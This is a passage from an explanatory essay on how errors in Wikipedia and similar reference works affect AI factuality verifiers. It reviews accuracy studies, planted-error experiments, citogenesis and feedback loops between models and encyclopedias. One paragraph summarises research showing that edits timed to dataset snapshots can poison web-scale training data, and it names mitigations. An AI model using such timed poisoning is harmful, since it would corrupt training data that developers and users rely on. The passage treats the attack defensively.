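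Real databases have shown a similar pattern. In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) checked 37 enzyme families whose functions laboratory work had firmly established. In the large database GenBank NR, almost none of the sequences submitted in 1993 had a wrong description, but about 40% of those submitted in 2005 did. When they later rechecked 111 of the errors, 96% of the descriptions had not changed. In Swiss-Prot, which human curators maintain, the error rate was close to zero for most families.

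These figures are consistent with the percolation model but do not prove it. About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR were descriptions more specific than the evidence justified, and software can make that mistake without copying an existing error. The contrast with Swiss-Prot is more informative, because it suggests that manual checking can keep errors rare even while they accumulate in other databases.

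The consequences may also have been milder than biologists once feared. In *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Pop, Attwood and colleagues (2025) judge that errors have had a limited effect on computational biology, perhaps because they cancel out, because good data outweighs them, or because follow-up experiments catch them. They also note that few researchers have tried to measure the errors systematically, and describe a group of enzymes that biologists mislabeled in the 1990s, with effects that lasted more than 20 years.

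#### Retraining under a biased verifier

Copying in a database needs no verifier, but *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a training loop that has one. A model generates data, a verifier discards whatever looks wrong, and the model retrains on the rest. Without the verifier, repeating this loop can make the model steadily worse, a problem known as model collapse.

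Their mathematical version uses linear regression, in which the model estimates a list of unknown numbers. The verifier has its own estimate, which may be off, and accepts any data point close enough to what that estimate predicts. Yi and colleagues proved that if the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the model's estimate converges to the verifier's. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same estimate. In their setup, the model ends up at the center of the verifier's range of possible values, even though that range always includes the true values.

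For example, suppose the true value is 100, the verifier's estimate is 102, and each round of retraining closes a fifth of the distance to the verifier's estimate. Ignoring random noise, a model that starts at 95 reaches 99.7 after five rounds, then passes 100 and settles at 102. Its error falls from 5 to almost zero and then rises to 2, but a developer who stopped measuring after five rounds would see only the improvement. A model that starts at 110 improves with every round, while one that starts at 101 gets worse.

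Like this verifier, a frozen copy of Wikipedia never changes. But the comparison is limited because there is no halfway point between 1492 and 1515 for a model to pass through. The theorem also covers only models retrained solely on their own output, so adding new human text could change the result. And it assumes that one correct setting of the model exists, which Yi and colleagues acknowledge may not be true for language.

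#### People and models that learn from each other

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a feedback loop in which both the AI and the people can change their estimates. One AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate the same quantity. The people keep making noisy measurements of their own and also give the AI's estimate a weight of λ₂. The AI forms its estimate from theirs, giving each a weight of λ₁. The people treat the AI as an independent source, but its estimate already contains their own measurements, so they count those twice. Their increased confidence then feeds into the AI's estimate and back to them.

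The result depends on the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, the factor by which an old belief's weight is multiplied on each pass through the loop. If it is below 1, old beliefs lose weight and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the weight of the earliest measurements grows exponentially, while new ones arrive at a steady rate and can't outweigh them. The group then becomes certain of whatever value the early noise favored. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 if both weights are slightly above 0.1.

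For a loop between one model and one encyclopedia, N − 1 is 1, so the product exceeds 1 only if at least one of them gives the other's claims more weight than its own evidence. This condition seems demanding, but it becomes easier to meet when many publications use the same model and the model learns from all of them.

Some of the assumptions are clearly too pessimistic. People who know that a chatbot is repeating Wikipedia can discount its answers. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking and abilities an AI doesn't learn from people work against lock-in. Their evidence from real ChatGPT conversations concerns the variety of concepts in users' messages, which fell after some model releases and rose in other cases. It doesn't show whether people converge on a false fact.

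### How much depends on correction

None of these models gives a figure for Wikipedia. A much simpler one, offered purely as an illustration, shows which figures would matter. Let E be the share of an encyclopedia's claims that are wrong. Each year editors add AI text equal to a share s of the whole. A share q of its claims are fresh errors, and it also repeats a share m of the existing errors on the subjects it covers. Editors correct a share k of all existing errors each year. Then

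E next year = E + s(q + mE) − kE

and the error rate settles where additions and corrections balance:

E = s·q / (k − s·m)

Suppose AI text equal to 5% of the encyclopedia arrives each year, 4% of its claims are fresh errors, and it repeats half of the existing ones:

| Errors corrected each year (k) | Error rate settles at | If AI text repeated no existing errors | Years to get halfway there from zero |
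|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1 |
| 20% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 4 |
| 10% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 9 |
| 5% | 8.0% | 4.0% | 27 |
| 3% | 40% | 6.7% | 138 |

When editors correct errors quickly, repetition has little effect, because most errors are gone before anyone can copy them. When correction is slow, a small change in k has a large effect. Cutting k from 50% to 45% raises the final error rate only from 0.42% to 0.47%, but cutting it from 5% to 4.5% raises the rate from 8% to 10%. If k is 2.5% or lower, corrections can't keep up with repetition and the error rate never settles. The formula then breaks down, because the error rate can't exceed 100%. The 40% in the last row is not a forecast, because Wikipedia and AI won't stay the same for 138 years.

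The model leaves out the mistakes that people add themselves, and it treats q, m and k as fixed. Better AI systems would lower q and could also raise k. In a test by Semnani and colleagues, eight experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions in the same time with an AI tool. But volunteers have limited hours. If they can correct only a fixed number of errors a year, k falls as errors accumulate, and the encyclopedia could drift from the top of the table toward the bottom.

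Using a single k for every error is also unrealistic. Suppose that half of new errors are easy to spot, and editors correct 50% of those each year, while the other half look well sourced, and editors correct only 4%. Putting the average rate, 27%, into the formula gives a final error rate of 0.8%. Calculating the two groups separately gives 0.2% for the easy errors and 6.7% for the hard ones, a total of 6.9%. Almost all the remaining errors look well sourced, and a circular footnote can move an error into that group.

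## Accuracy studies: how often reference works are wrong

The harm a fixed answer key can do depends on how many of its claims are false. Researchers have tried to measure this for Wikipedia since 2005. One group found that 99.7% of the statements it checked were correct, while a later test found errors in 90% of the articles. Both results can be true, because an article with hundreds of statements counts as having an error if even one of them is wrong.

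### Wikipedia against Britannica

The most famous comparison appeared in the science journal Nature in December 2005, when Wikipedia was four years old. The journal's news staff took entries on a range of scientific topics from the websites of Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica. They sent experts 50 pairs of entries, each pair on the same topic, without telling them which entry came from which encyclopedia, and got 42 usable reviews back. The experts reported 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per entry. They found only four serious errors, such as misunderstanding an important concept, in each encyclopedia.

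The worst pair of entries was on Dmitri Mendeleev, one of the creators of the periodic table. Michael Gordin, a historian who had written a book about him, found 19 errors in Wikipedia's entry and eight in Britannica's. One of the smaller errors was calling Mendeleev the 14th child in his family instead of the 13th, which is the kind of claim a verifier looks up.

Three months later, Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) called the study worthless and demanded a full retraction. Nature (2006) refused. The main points of the dispute were these:

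| Britannica's objection | Nature's answer |
|---|---|
| The headline said that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica, though it had a third more faults. | The description was reasonable, and the article gave the full figures. |
| Some of the texts came from Britannica's yearbook or its student encyclopedia. | The study compared websites, and Britannica's site offered these texts on the chosen topics. |
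| One reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and then reported omissions. | In a few cases the staff sent excerpts to keep the lengths comparable, and they did this for both encyclopedias. |
| The staff stitched together passages from two articles on the aldol reaction and added words of their own. | The staff had checked a charge that one text came from outside Britannica's site, and were confident that it was false. |
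| Nobody checked the reviewers' claims. One reviewer "corrected" the Italian town of Crotone to "Crotona". | True, but the reviewers didn't know which encyclopedia they were reading, so their mistakes would not favor either one. |
| Many "omissions" were editorial choices, such as describing the Haber-Bosch process in words without its chemical equation. | Turning comments into counts took some judgment, which the staff applied fairly. |
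| Nature would not release the reviewers' full reports. | It had sent Britannica every comment that it counted as an inaccuracy. |

Nature's point about blind reviewing is a good defense of the comparison. If a fifth of the reviewers' complaints were mistaken, that would probably be true for both encyclopedias, and Wikipedia would still come out somewhat worse. But even with blind reviewing, unchecked complaints could have inflated both totals. The totals matter more than the ranking for measuring how often a reference work is wrong.

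Nature also noted that Britannica disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points. Even if Britannica was right about all of those, at least 62 of its 123 faults would remain, or about 1.5 per entry. A developer who replaced Wikipedia with a professionally edited encyclopedia would therefore still have errors in the answer key.

The published totals also combine omissions with false statements, and only the false statements would lead a verifier to reward a falsehood. No one counted the correct statements either, so four faults in an entry could mean that 4% of its claims are wrong if it makes 100, or 1% if it makes 400.

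### Why the subject studies disagree

Mesgari, Okoli and colleagues (2015), in *The sum of all human knowledge*, reviewed the research on Wikipedia's content up to June 2011. They list 15 assessments of its reliability, nine favorable and six unfavorable. Most of the unfavorable ones concerned health, which the reviewers thought unsurprising given the stakes for patients.

Some of the unfavorable verdicts on Wikipedia have little to do with false statements. Clauson and colleagues (2008) looked up 80 questions about drugs in Wikipedia and in Medscape Drug Reference, a professionally edited database. They found answers to 82.5% of the questions in Medscape and 40% in Wikipedia. But they found four factual errors in Medscape and none in Wikipedia, whose style guide discourages editors from giving detailed dosages. Brown (2011) examined thousands of Wikipedia articles on American politics and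 found them almost always accurate, but with a great many omissions. A verifier could have used the Wikipedia articles from either study with little risk of rewarding falsehoods. However, Lavsa and colleagues (2011) judged that Wikipedia's articles on 20 commonly prescribed drugs were often inaccurate as well as incomplete.

The most favorable result also concerns drugs. Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, picked 100 drugs at random from a list that medical students in Munich have to learn. They collected the statements about each drug that two standard textbooks had in common and looked for them in the German Wikipedia. Wikipedia had 83.8% of these statements, and its accuracy was 99.7%. For 50 drugs in the English Wikipedia, accuracy was similar and completeness was 93.1%.

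The paper defines accuracy as the number of correct statements in Wikipedia divided by the number of statements shared by the textbooks. The 99.7% figure can't come from that formula, because accuracy would then be no higher than completeness. It is presumably the share of correct statements among those that Wikipedia included.

This method tests Wikipedia where it is most likely to be right. The two German textbooks overlapped by only 55%, and the test used only the material they shared. It also excluded anything in Wikipedia that neither book mentioned, such as a drug's history or patents, so false claims there could not lower the score. The result is good evidence that Wikipedia gets textbook pharmacology right. But a language model is least likely to need correcting on textbook facts, because they usually appear many times in its training data.

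Reavley and colleagues (2012), in *Quality of information sources about mental disorders*, asked experts to rate material on ten topics from 14 popular websites, Encyclopædia Britannica and a psychiatry textbook. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that Wikipedia was generally as good as the other sources or better on depression and schizophrenia. The experts rated accuracy, breadth, referencing, readability and how current the material was, so a high rating doesn't tell us how many statements were false. *Assessment of medical information on irritable bowel syndrome information in Wikipedia* (2024) compared Wikipedia with the Chinese Baidu Encyclopedia. Wikipedia's articles on bowel disorders got higher total scores on two standard checklists for health information, but these also rate quality and don't count errors.

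A May 2014 study in *The Journal of the American Osteopathic Association* was much more negative, concluding that most Wikipedia articles on the ten most costly medical conditions in the United States contained errors when compared with peer-reviewed sources. Many news outlets told readers not to trust Wikipedia on medicine. Some of Wikipedia's medical contributors replied that the sample was too small, and that the encyclopedia is meant to reflect mainstream sources and so will be as inaccurate as they are. They also thought the study might have understated the problem, because it ignored omissions.

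The two results from 2014 conflict less than they seem to, because one is about statements and the other about articles. If each claim in an article is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, an article with n claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − e)^n

An article with 100 claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one error if the error rate per claim is 0.3%, and an 87% chance if the rate is 2%. So most articles can contain an error even when 98% of their claims are true. A verifier checks claims one at a time, so the error rate per claim is the relevant one, but few studies report it.

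### Newer checks with AI's help

Expert reviews are slow, but AI systems now make it possible to check many more articles. *How bad (or good) is Wikipedia?* (Smallbones and Kolbe, 2025) describes an investigation that the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung* published in July 2025. Its reporters had an AI system look for anything suspicious in more than 1,000 random articles from the German Wikipedia. The newspaper's archive staff then checked what the system found and counted a page as faulty only if two of them were convinced of the error.

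More than a third of the Wikipedia pages checked had a problem. At least 20% contained outdated information, and almost as many contained information that had never been correct, according to heise online's *Wikipedia criticized for many errors and outdated information*. For example, one article put the number of Indonesian speakers at 160 million, although the number had long been above 200 million. The article on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* named the wrong production company for its director, Stanley Kubrick.

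Outdated claims are a particular problem for a verifier that uses a snapshot, because a page that was right when it was copied can go out of date while training still relies on it. Claims that were never true are more like the 1492 dukedom. If a typical article made 50 claims, finding one such error in one article out of five would correspond to only about 0.4% of claims.

Some of the newspaper's findings were wrong. It later admitted a mistake about the A99, a Scottish road that does continue past its junction with the A836. Another finding concerned the birth year of the politician Angelica Balabanoff, who, according to a 2016 biography, gave several different dates and claimed to be younger than she was. The German article now explains the disagreement, which an answer key that allows only one year could not do. However, the archive staff never saw the errors that the AI system missed,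 so the true share of faulty pages may well be higher.

Bayer (2025), in *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, ran a similar test on featured articles, the 0.1% of articles that have earned Wikipedia's highest rating after a review that covers accuracy. Every day for a month from October 5, 2025, Bayer asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to find at least one error in the featured article on Wikipedia's front page. Bayer, who has edited Wikipedia since 2003, then checked each answer. In 28 of the 31 articles, GPT-5 found at least one error that Bayer accepted as valid.

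Some of these errors came from the way Wikipedia assembles a page. The article on Ulfcytel, a medieval English military leader, gave five miles as ten kilometers because of a setting in the template that converts units. Others came from careless paraphrase. The article on the historian Jozo Tomasevich stated that the Pelješac peninsula in Croatia had no roads until 1946, but its cited source said only that there were none for vehicles. The article on 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, resembled the Châtellerault case, with 70 floors in its infobox and 67 in its opening text. A vandal apparently introduced the wrong number.

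Bayer could not settle whether *People* magazine had ranked the actor Chris Pratt second among the sexiest men of 2014, as Wikipedia's article said. GPT-5 flagged the claim on the grounds that the magazine names a single winner and doesn't number the rest, and Bayer thought this was probably right. But the *HuffPost* article that Wikipedia cited clearly supported the ranking. A verifier that checked both Wikipedia and its source would find that they agreed and reward a claim that is probably false.

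GPT-5 also raised false alarms. It reported that a hyphen was missing when it was there, and it measured one site's distance from the sea using the wrong point on the coast. If Bayer had not checked its corrections, some would have added new errors to Wikipedia.

Featured articles are long, so a rate of 90% can still mean that few of their claims are wrong. Bayer had corrected 35 errors by the time of publication. If the 31 articles made 300 claims each, that would be one wrong claim in about 270. The real error rate is probably higher, since GPT-5 had been asked for only one error and usually stopped after one or two.

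### The audit of contradictions

Semnani and colleagues sampled single facts, which avoided the problem of counting articles. They checked only whether each fact contradicted something else in Wikipedia, so they did not need to consult outside sources.

CLAIRE, a program built around a large language model, looks for contradictions in Wikipedia. It searches the text, tables and infoboxes for passages related to a fact, and uses what it finds to choose the next search. It can also look up how two people with the same name differ and get explanations of unfamiliar terms. It then scores the fact from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent, and shows the evidence to a person, who decides whether the fact is inconsistent.

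The researchers applied CLAIRE to 700 facts drawn at random from the English Wikipedia. It flagged 44 of them, or 6.3%, and people confirmed 23 as real contradictions. The confirmed share is p = 23/700, or about 3.3%, and the margin of error at 99% confidence is

2.576 × √(p(1 − p) / 700) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

This puts the rate between 1.6% and 5.0%. For the whole encyclopedia, that means somewhere between 37.6 million and 121.9 million inconsistent facts.

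The margin of error accounts only for random variation in sampling, not for contradictions that CLAIRE missed, so Semnani and colleagues call 3.3% a lower bound. Their results on WikiCollide, a set of 955 facts that people labeled as consistent or inconsistent, give some idea of how much CLAIRE might miss. Given one fact of each kind from the portion reserved for testing, CLAIRE scored the inconsistent one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WikiCollide is harder than an ordinary sample, though, because a filter had already removed obviously consistent facts.

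The same filter explains why 34.7% of the facts in WikiCollide are inconsistent. The researchers started with 89,300 facts from important articles and kept those most likely to conflict with something, so Bayer warns that the set doesn't represent Wikipedia as a whole. It is more useful for showing what kinds of contradictions occur. Of these, 54.7% involve numbers, including many dates and quantities that are off by one. In one case, the article on Oscar Niemeyer gave the architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's article gave a birth date in February 1902, which would make him 34.

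Some cases depend on how strictly one judges a contradiction. One article gives the height of Half Dome, a cliff in Yosemite, as 4,800 feet above the valley floor, and another gives 4,737. That could be a contradiction or just rounding. Differing definitions account for another 10.6% of the inconsistencies in WikiCollide, and in those cases both statements may be defensible.

#### From contradictions to errors

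To get from the contradiction rate to an error rate, we would need two more numbers. Let c be the share of facts that contradict another fact, h the share of those that are false, and u the share of all the other facts that are false. The error rate is then

E = c·h + (1 − c)·u

The audit estimates only c, the share of facts that contradict other facts, and not h, the share of those contradictory facts that are false. If c is 3.3% and h is one half, contradictory facts contribute 1.65 percentage points to the error rate. But h could be much lower. If one wrong infobox conflicts with five correct passages, all six facts count as inconsistent, but only one is false.

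The value of u matters more, and the audit doesn't measure it. If h is one half, the total error rate is 1.65% when u is zero, 2.6% when u is 1%, and 6.5% when u is 5%. The 3.3% could therefore overestimate or underestimate the share of facts that are wrong. A verifier also can't catch the errors counted in u.

Semnani and colleagues also report rates by subject, from 5.6% in mathematics to 17.7% in history. The main text calls these inconsistency rates, but the appendix chart labels them "potentially inconsistent", which suggests that they count CLAIRE's unconfirmed flags. Almost half of the flags in the main sample were false alarms.

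Even if the subject rates count only flagged facts, they are hard to reconcile with the overall result. Nine of the ten subjects have rates of 9.4% or more, yet CLAIRE flagged only 6.3% of the 700 facts. If every fact belonged to one of the ten subjects, more than 80% would have to be about mathematics for the average to be that low. The ranking may still be informative, since history articles plausibly contain more conflicting dates than mathematics articles. But the percentages can't be used as error rates, or even as rates of confirmed contradictions.

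### Errors in the answer keys of tests

Contradictions in Wikipedia also get into the tests that researchers build from it. Semnani and colleagues found conflicts for 7.3% of the "supported" claims in FEVEROUS. They also checked AmbigQA, a question set in which each question is meant to have a single answer. They turned each question and its official answer into a statement and looked for contradictions as before. For 4.0% of the questions (±1.1 points), something else in the same copy of Wikipedia contradicted the official answer.

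As with the 3.3%, this doesn't mean that 4.0% of the official answers are wrong. Suppose half of that 4.0% are, which would be 20 answers in a test of 1,000 questions. A model that answered every question correctly would score 98%, while one that repeated Wikipedia's mistakes on those 20 would score 100%. The two-point difference hardly matters when models score 60%, but it can decide the ranking when the best ones are a point or two apart.

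Editors have already found some of the contradictions and marked them with warning tags. Hou and colleagues collected about 1,200 such articles for WikiContradict, a 2024 test of how models handle conflicting passages. People who turn Wikipedia into training data typically remove these tags, they note in a passage quoted by Bayer. If developers prepare a verifier's snapshot this way, the verifier loses a warning that human readers of the page would see.

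### Obscure topics

Errors in the ground truth should do the most harm on obscure topics, but accuracy studies have mostly tested prominent or carefully reviewed articles. Nature could only use topics that Britannica also covered, Kräenbring and colleagues chose drugs that every medical student learns, and Bayer used the articles that Wikipedia's editors had reviewed most carefully. Even WikiCollide comes from a list of 50,000 articles that editors consider especially important.

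The German newspaper and Semnani and colleagues sampled at random, so their samples include obscure pages. The newspaper found problems on more than a third of pages, while Bayer's figure for featured articles was 90%. This difference doesn't show that ordinary articles are cleaner, because featured articles tend to be much longer and the two tests used different languages and checks. Semnani and colleagues confirmed only 23 contradictions, too few to break down by how many people read each article.

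Obscure pages are likely to have more errors. Commenting on the newspaper's findings, the organizational researcher Leonhard Dobusch observed that editors usually improve an article quickly when it suddenly attracts wide interest. Most articles never attract that interest. According to Smallbones and Kolbe, the German Wikipedia has about half as many volunteers as in 2008 and about four times as many articles. The average page therefore probably gets less attention than it used to.

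Measuring the difference would take a large study. If 2% of the claims in popular articles were false and 4% of those in obscure ones, researchers would need to check about 1,140 claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The annotators for WikiCollide took an average of 6.5 minutes per fact, with the evidence from Wikipedia already laid out. At that speed, checking both groups would take nearly 250 hours. Comparing the claims with outside sources would take longer, and for some obscure claims the only published source may be the one the article cites.

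## Field experiments: how long errors last and how far they travel

An accuracy study counts the errors in an encyclopedia at one moment, so it can't show how long they have been there or whether anybody has copied them. A few people have deliberately put false claims into Wikipedia to see how long they last. Other researchers have added accurate new articles and looked for their influence in scientific papers and court judgments.

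### Planted errors

In August 2004 Alexander Halavais, a communications scholar, made 13 false changes to 13 Wikipedia articles. One was the claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. Halavais planned to leave the errors in place for about two weeks and expected most of them to survive, according to an announcement that CommerceNet reprinted. Editors removed all 13 within hours.

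But Halavais made every change under the same invented name, and Wikipedia lists all of an account's edits on one page. An editor who caught one obvious error could open that list and check the rest. The result may show only how quickly editors caught the easiest of the 13 errors to spot.

The philosopher P. D. Magnus tried to make his false edits harder to trace. In November and December 2007, he added short "fibs" to Wikipedia articles about philosophers, in a study reported in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2008). The raw data in his *Fibs in the Wikipedia* cover 36 fibs. Within 48 hours, editors had removed 15, marked three as needing a citation and left the other 18 alone.

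Some of the removals were still linked. One editor, who mostly patrolled recent changes for vandalism, removed a fib about Carl Hempel and then the next two in the order Magnus had entered them. Another editor undid three in a row. If each of these runs counts as a single catch, editors caught 11 of 32, or 34%. Anderson (2008) in *48 Hours on Wikipedia* put the share of fibs that patrolling editors fixed at 20–25%.

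Fourteen of the 15 removals came within eight hours, and the last came after 21 hours. Editors removed none of the 21 remaining fibs on the second day, though about nine would have gone if the chance of removal had stayed the same. A new edit seems to get a burst of attention and then stay until a reader happens to notice it. A fib about David Hume's wrestling got its "citation needed" tag after 52 hours, only because an editor had come to clean up obscenities that a vandal had just written in the same article.

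Subtle errors tend to last longer, but luck matters too. A sentence about a wild dog mauling the young Kierkegaard lasted two minutes, while nobody corrected a much more plausible one about lost drafts of George Berkeley's *Principles*. But an implausible remark attributed to Karl Popper, that nothing prepares the mind for philosophy like milking a cow, also went uncorrected.

Magnus repeated the experiment between July and November 2022 (*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, 2023). He reused 33 of the fibs word for word, adding them one at a time from various IP addresses. Editors corrected 12 of them (36%) within 48 hours. According to a passage quoted in *Readers prefer ChatGPT over Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2023), this matches the adjusted figure from the first study. With only 33 fibs, the margin of error is about plus or minus 16 percentage points, so editors could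 have become somewhat quicker or slower without the experiment detecting it.

Gregory Kohs left false claims in place for much longer. Durusau (2015), in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist*, quoted Kohs's own report that 63% of them lasted for weeks or months. Kohs counted 30 articles, though some accounts say 31. The percentage fits 30 (19 of 30 is 63%) but not 31 (19 of 31 is 61%, and 20 of 31 is 65%).

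Three of the articles drew more than 125,000 views in total while their false claims stood. One claim was that the body causes pain from inflammation by releasing rhyolite, a volcanic rock. Kohs had fixed eight articles when an administrator blocked his account. Another editor then began restoring the falsehoods, on the theory that editors should undo whatever a blocked user has done.

Kohs's result agrees well with Magnus's, though it looks like the opposite of Halavais's. In 2022, 64% of Magnus's fibs were still uncorrected when he removed them after two days. Kohs's experiment suggests that many would otherwise have lasted for weeks. However, Kohs chose both the claims and the articles, and 30 is a small sample, so 63% is not a survival rate for errors in general.

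### What a snapshot catches

The longer an error lasts, the more likely it is to be in a snapshot. If Wikipedia released one snapshot every 30 days, an error that lasted four minutes would have about a 1 in 10,800 chance of being in one, and an error that lasted more than 30 days would certainly be in at least one.

The number of errors present at a typical moment is

stock of errors = arrival rate × average lifetime

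Suppose 100 errors arrive every day, of which 90 last one day and 10 last 1,000 days. The short-lived ones add 90 × 1 = 90 errors to the stock, and the long-lived ones add 10 × 1,000 = 10,000. A snapshot would therefore contain 10,090 errors, and 99% of them would be the long-lived kind. Long-lived errors can dominate even when they are much rarer than this:

| New errors a day that last 1 day | New errors a day that last 1,000 days | Errors in a snapshot | Share that are long-lived |
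|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 10,090 | 99% |
| 99 | 1 | 1,099 | 91% |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | about 200 | 50% |

The formula assumes that errors have been arriving and disappearing at these rates for a long time. In the first row, removing the short-lived errors twice as fast would take only 45 errors out of the snapshot, while removing the long-lived ones twice as fast would take out 5,000.

The lifetimes of real errors may be just as uneven. The Signpost (2009) published a study in which a Wikipedia editor took 100 random articles, looked for the latest clear case of vandalism in each, and timed its removal. Of the 25 cases listed, 23 had been corrected. Their median lifetime was four minutes, but one lasted 106 days, which was 89% of the total time that the 23 were visible. The remaining two cases were still there when the editor found them.

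The author argued that an average lifetime is meaningless for data like these. If the share of vandalism that survives longer than a time t falls in proportion to t^(−α), and α is below 1, the average rises without limit the longer one watches. The author estimated α at between 0.25 and 0.40. By the formula above, the stock of errors would then keep growing as Wikipedia aged, but 25 cases are weak evidence for that conclusion. Other editors also pointed out that the sampling gave too little weight to heavily vandalized articles, where removal may be quicker, and missed old, subtle vandalism hidden behind a more recent case.

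A false claim planted deliberately in training data doesn't need to last long at its source. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that edits timed to a snapshot could reach training data even if editors soon removed them. They proposed making snapshot times harder to predict and giving editors time to correct changes before a snapshot is released.

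### Errors made in good faith

Most of the errors that matter for a factuality reward are probably honest mistakes, like the 1492 date for the dukedom of Châtellerault. None of the planting experiments measured how long honest mistakes last. Magnus's fibs came from anonymous users and had no citations, both of which make patrolling editors suspicious. A regular contributor who misreads a book and cites it attracts much less suspicion, so honest mistakes are likely to survive their first two days more often than the fibs did. But the fibs were mostly biographical trivia, and readers might have noticed a mistake about something more important sooner.

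Retracted research gives a more direct measure. When a journal retracts a paper that a Wikipedia article already cites, the article is left relying on discredited work, though the editor who cited it did nothing wrong. Haohan Shi of Northwestern University and colleagues found 1,181 citations of retracted papers in Wikipedia, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. Editors had added just over half of these citations before the retraction, and the median time to a correction for that group was 3.68 years.

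If editors corrected such citations at a steady rate, a median of 3.68 years would mean that they fixed about 17% a year, which is near the range where repeated errors began to add up in the earlier illustration. This is not a correction rate for false claims, because a retracted paper can still contain true ones. Editors can also look up retractions, whereas nobody announces a mistyped date. On a page with few readers, even a complete invention can last. For example, levon003 (2026) found a biography of a fictitious composer that had stood for more than 17 years.

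### From the encyclopedia to its sources

Circular sourcing also requires that people who write articles, books or court judgments take information from Wikipedia. Citations are a poor measure of how often this happens. Only 0.01% of scientific articles cite Wikipedia directly, but scientists may use an encyclopedia without admitting it, or see no need to cite what seems to be common knowledge.

In *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) looked for Wikipedia's influence in the wording of journal articles instead. Similar wording alone doesn't show influence, because a breakthrough in chemistry can lead to both a new Wikipedia article and many new papers, so they ran a randomized trial. Graduate students in chemistry wrote articles on topics that Wikipedia lacked, and the researchers published a random half and held back the rest. If Wikipedia has no influence, later papers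 should resemble the published and unpublished articles equally.

The later papers borrowed more from the published Wikipedia articles. Thompson and Hanley estimate that the average new chemistry article on Wikipedia caused changes in hundreds of related journal articles. They also found that papers gained citations after the new Wikipedia articles cited them. The Wikipedia articles averaged 4,400 views a month, according to MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where Thompson works.

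This is good evidence that Wikipedia influences what scientists write, but "changes" means shifts in vocabulary, which may be slight in any one paper. The method can't show that a scientist copied a particular claim. Some of the more detailed results also look fragile. An early eCampus News report said the effect was stronger in developing countries, but the later version of the paper found it strongest in the richest quarter of countries.

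Thompson later helped run a similar trial on judges, reported in *Trial by Internet* (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers chose Ireland because its courts follow precedent, as American and English courts do, and Wikipedia had hardly any articles on Irish cases. Law students and their teachers wrote articles about 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions. The researchers paired similar decisions and published one article from each pair, chosen at random. Most of the 77 published articles went online in May 2020, and the researchers stopped counting citations that December.

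The fuller analysis by Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, compares how citations changed in the two groups:

effect = change for cases with published articles − change for cases without

The subtraction matters because the pandemic reduced the number of judgments and therefore citations. In the High Court, monthly citations per case rose by 0.042 for cases with articles and fell by 0.089 for those without, an effect of 0.131. Adjusting for differences between the pairs changes the estimate to 0.129. Either figure is about two-thirds of the High Court's previous average of 0.193, or roughly ten extra citations a month across all 77 cases.

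The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court showed no measurable effect. Across all three courts, the increase was 23%. If the articles had no influence, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% to 12% of the time. MIT CSAIL's *How Wikipedia influences judicial behavior* calls the increase statistically significant, which is true for the High Court but not for the three courts combined.

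Thompson and colleagues suspect that workload explains the difference between the courts. The High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the higher courts. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary workload, and the courts differ in other ways, such as whether they hear witnesses.

More than four-fifths of the extra High Court citations were neutral and had little to do with the outcome of a case. The judge mentioned the earlier decision as background without relying on it or rejecting it. The wording of the judgments also became slightly more similar to that of the published articles, by 0.009 to 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The increase was about as large when the researchers left out the articles' quotations from the original decisions. This suggests that some people used the students' summaries and not just the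 links to the cases, though not all versions of the test were statistically significant. The researchers had no access to the lawyers' written arguments, so they couldn't tell whether the wording came through judges, their assistants or the lawyers.

The Irish articles were written to be as accurate as possible, so the trial tested Wikipedia's influence and not the spread of errors. False claims may spread less than accurate ones, because a judge who reads the original decision, or a chemist who knows the subject, can catch a mistake. During the trial, other Wikipedia editors made only minor changes to the formatting and style of the 77 articles. There may have been nothing to correct, but their edits give little reason to think that they would have found an error quickly.

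Planting a false claim and looking for it elsewhere tests the spread of errors directly. CJR's *The Wikiback Effect* describes how a man named Fitzgerald put invented quotations into a Wikipedia article to see which journalists would repeat them, and some soon did. This test needs no control group, since an invented quotation can't have come from anywhere else. But one test can't show how often journalists copy false claims, and Fitzgerald chose material likely to tempt them.

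Wikipedia's editors could later cite any of these journal articles, judgments or news stories, but neither randomized trial tracked whether claims returned to Wikipedia this way.

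## Case reports of circular sourcing

Wikipedia articles have repeatedly cited outside sources for false claims that those sources took from Wikipedia. Investigators can reconstruct individual cases in detail by comparing an article's edit history with the dates of the sources it cites.

The word citogenesis comes from a 2011 strip of Randall Munroe's web comic xkcd. xkcd's *Citogenesis* has four steps:

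1. Somebody types an invented fact into Wikipedia. In the comic, it is that Steven Chu, a future US energy secretary, designed the "scroll lock" key in a college project.
2. A rushed writer looks up Chu on Wikipedia and repeats the claim in an article.
3. Surprised readers flag the claim on Wikipedia, and a passing editor finds the writer's article and adds it as a citation.
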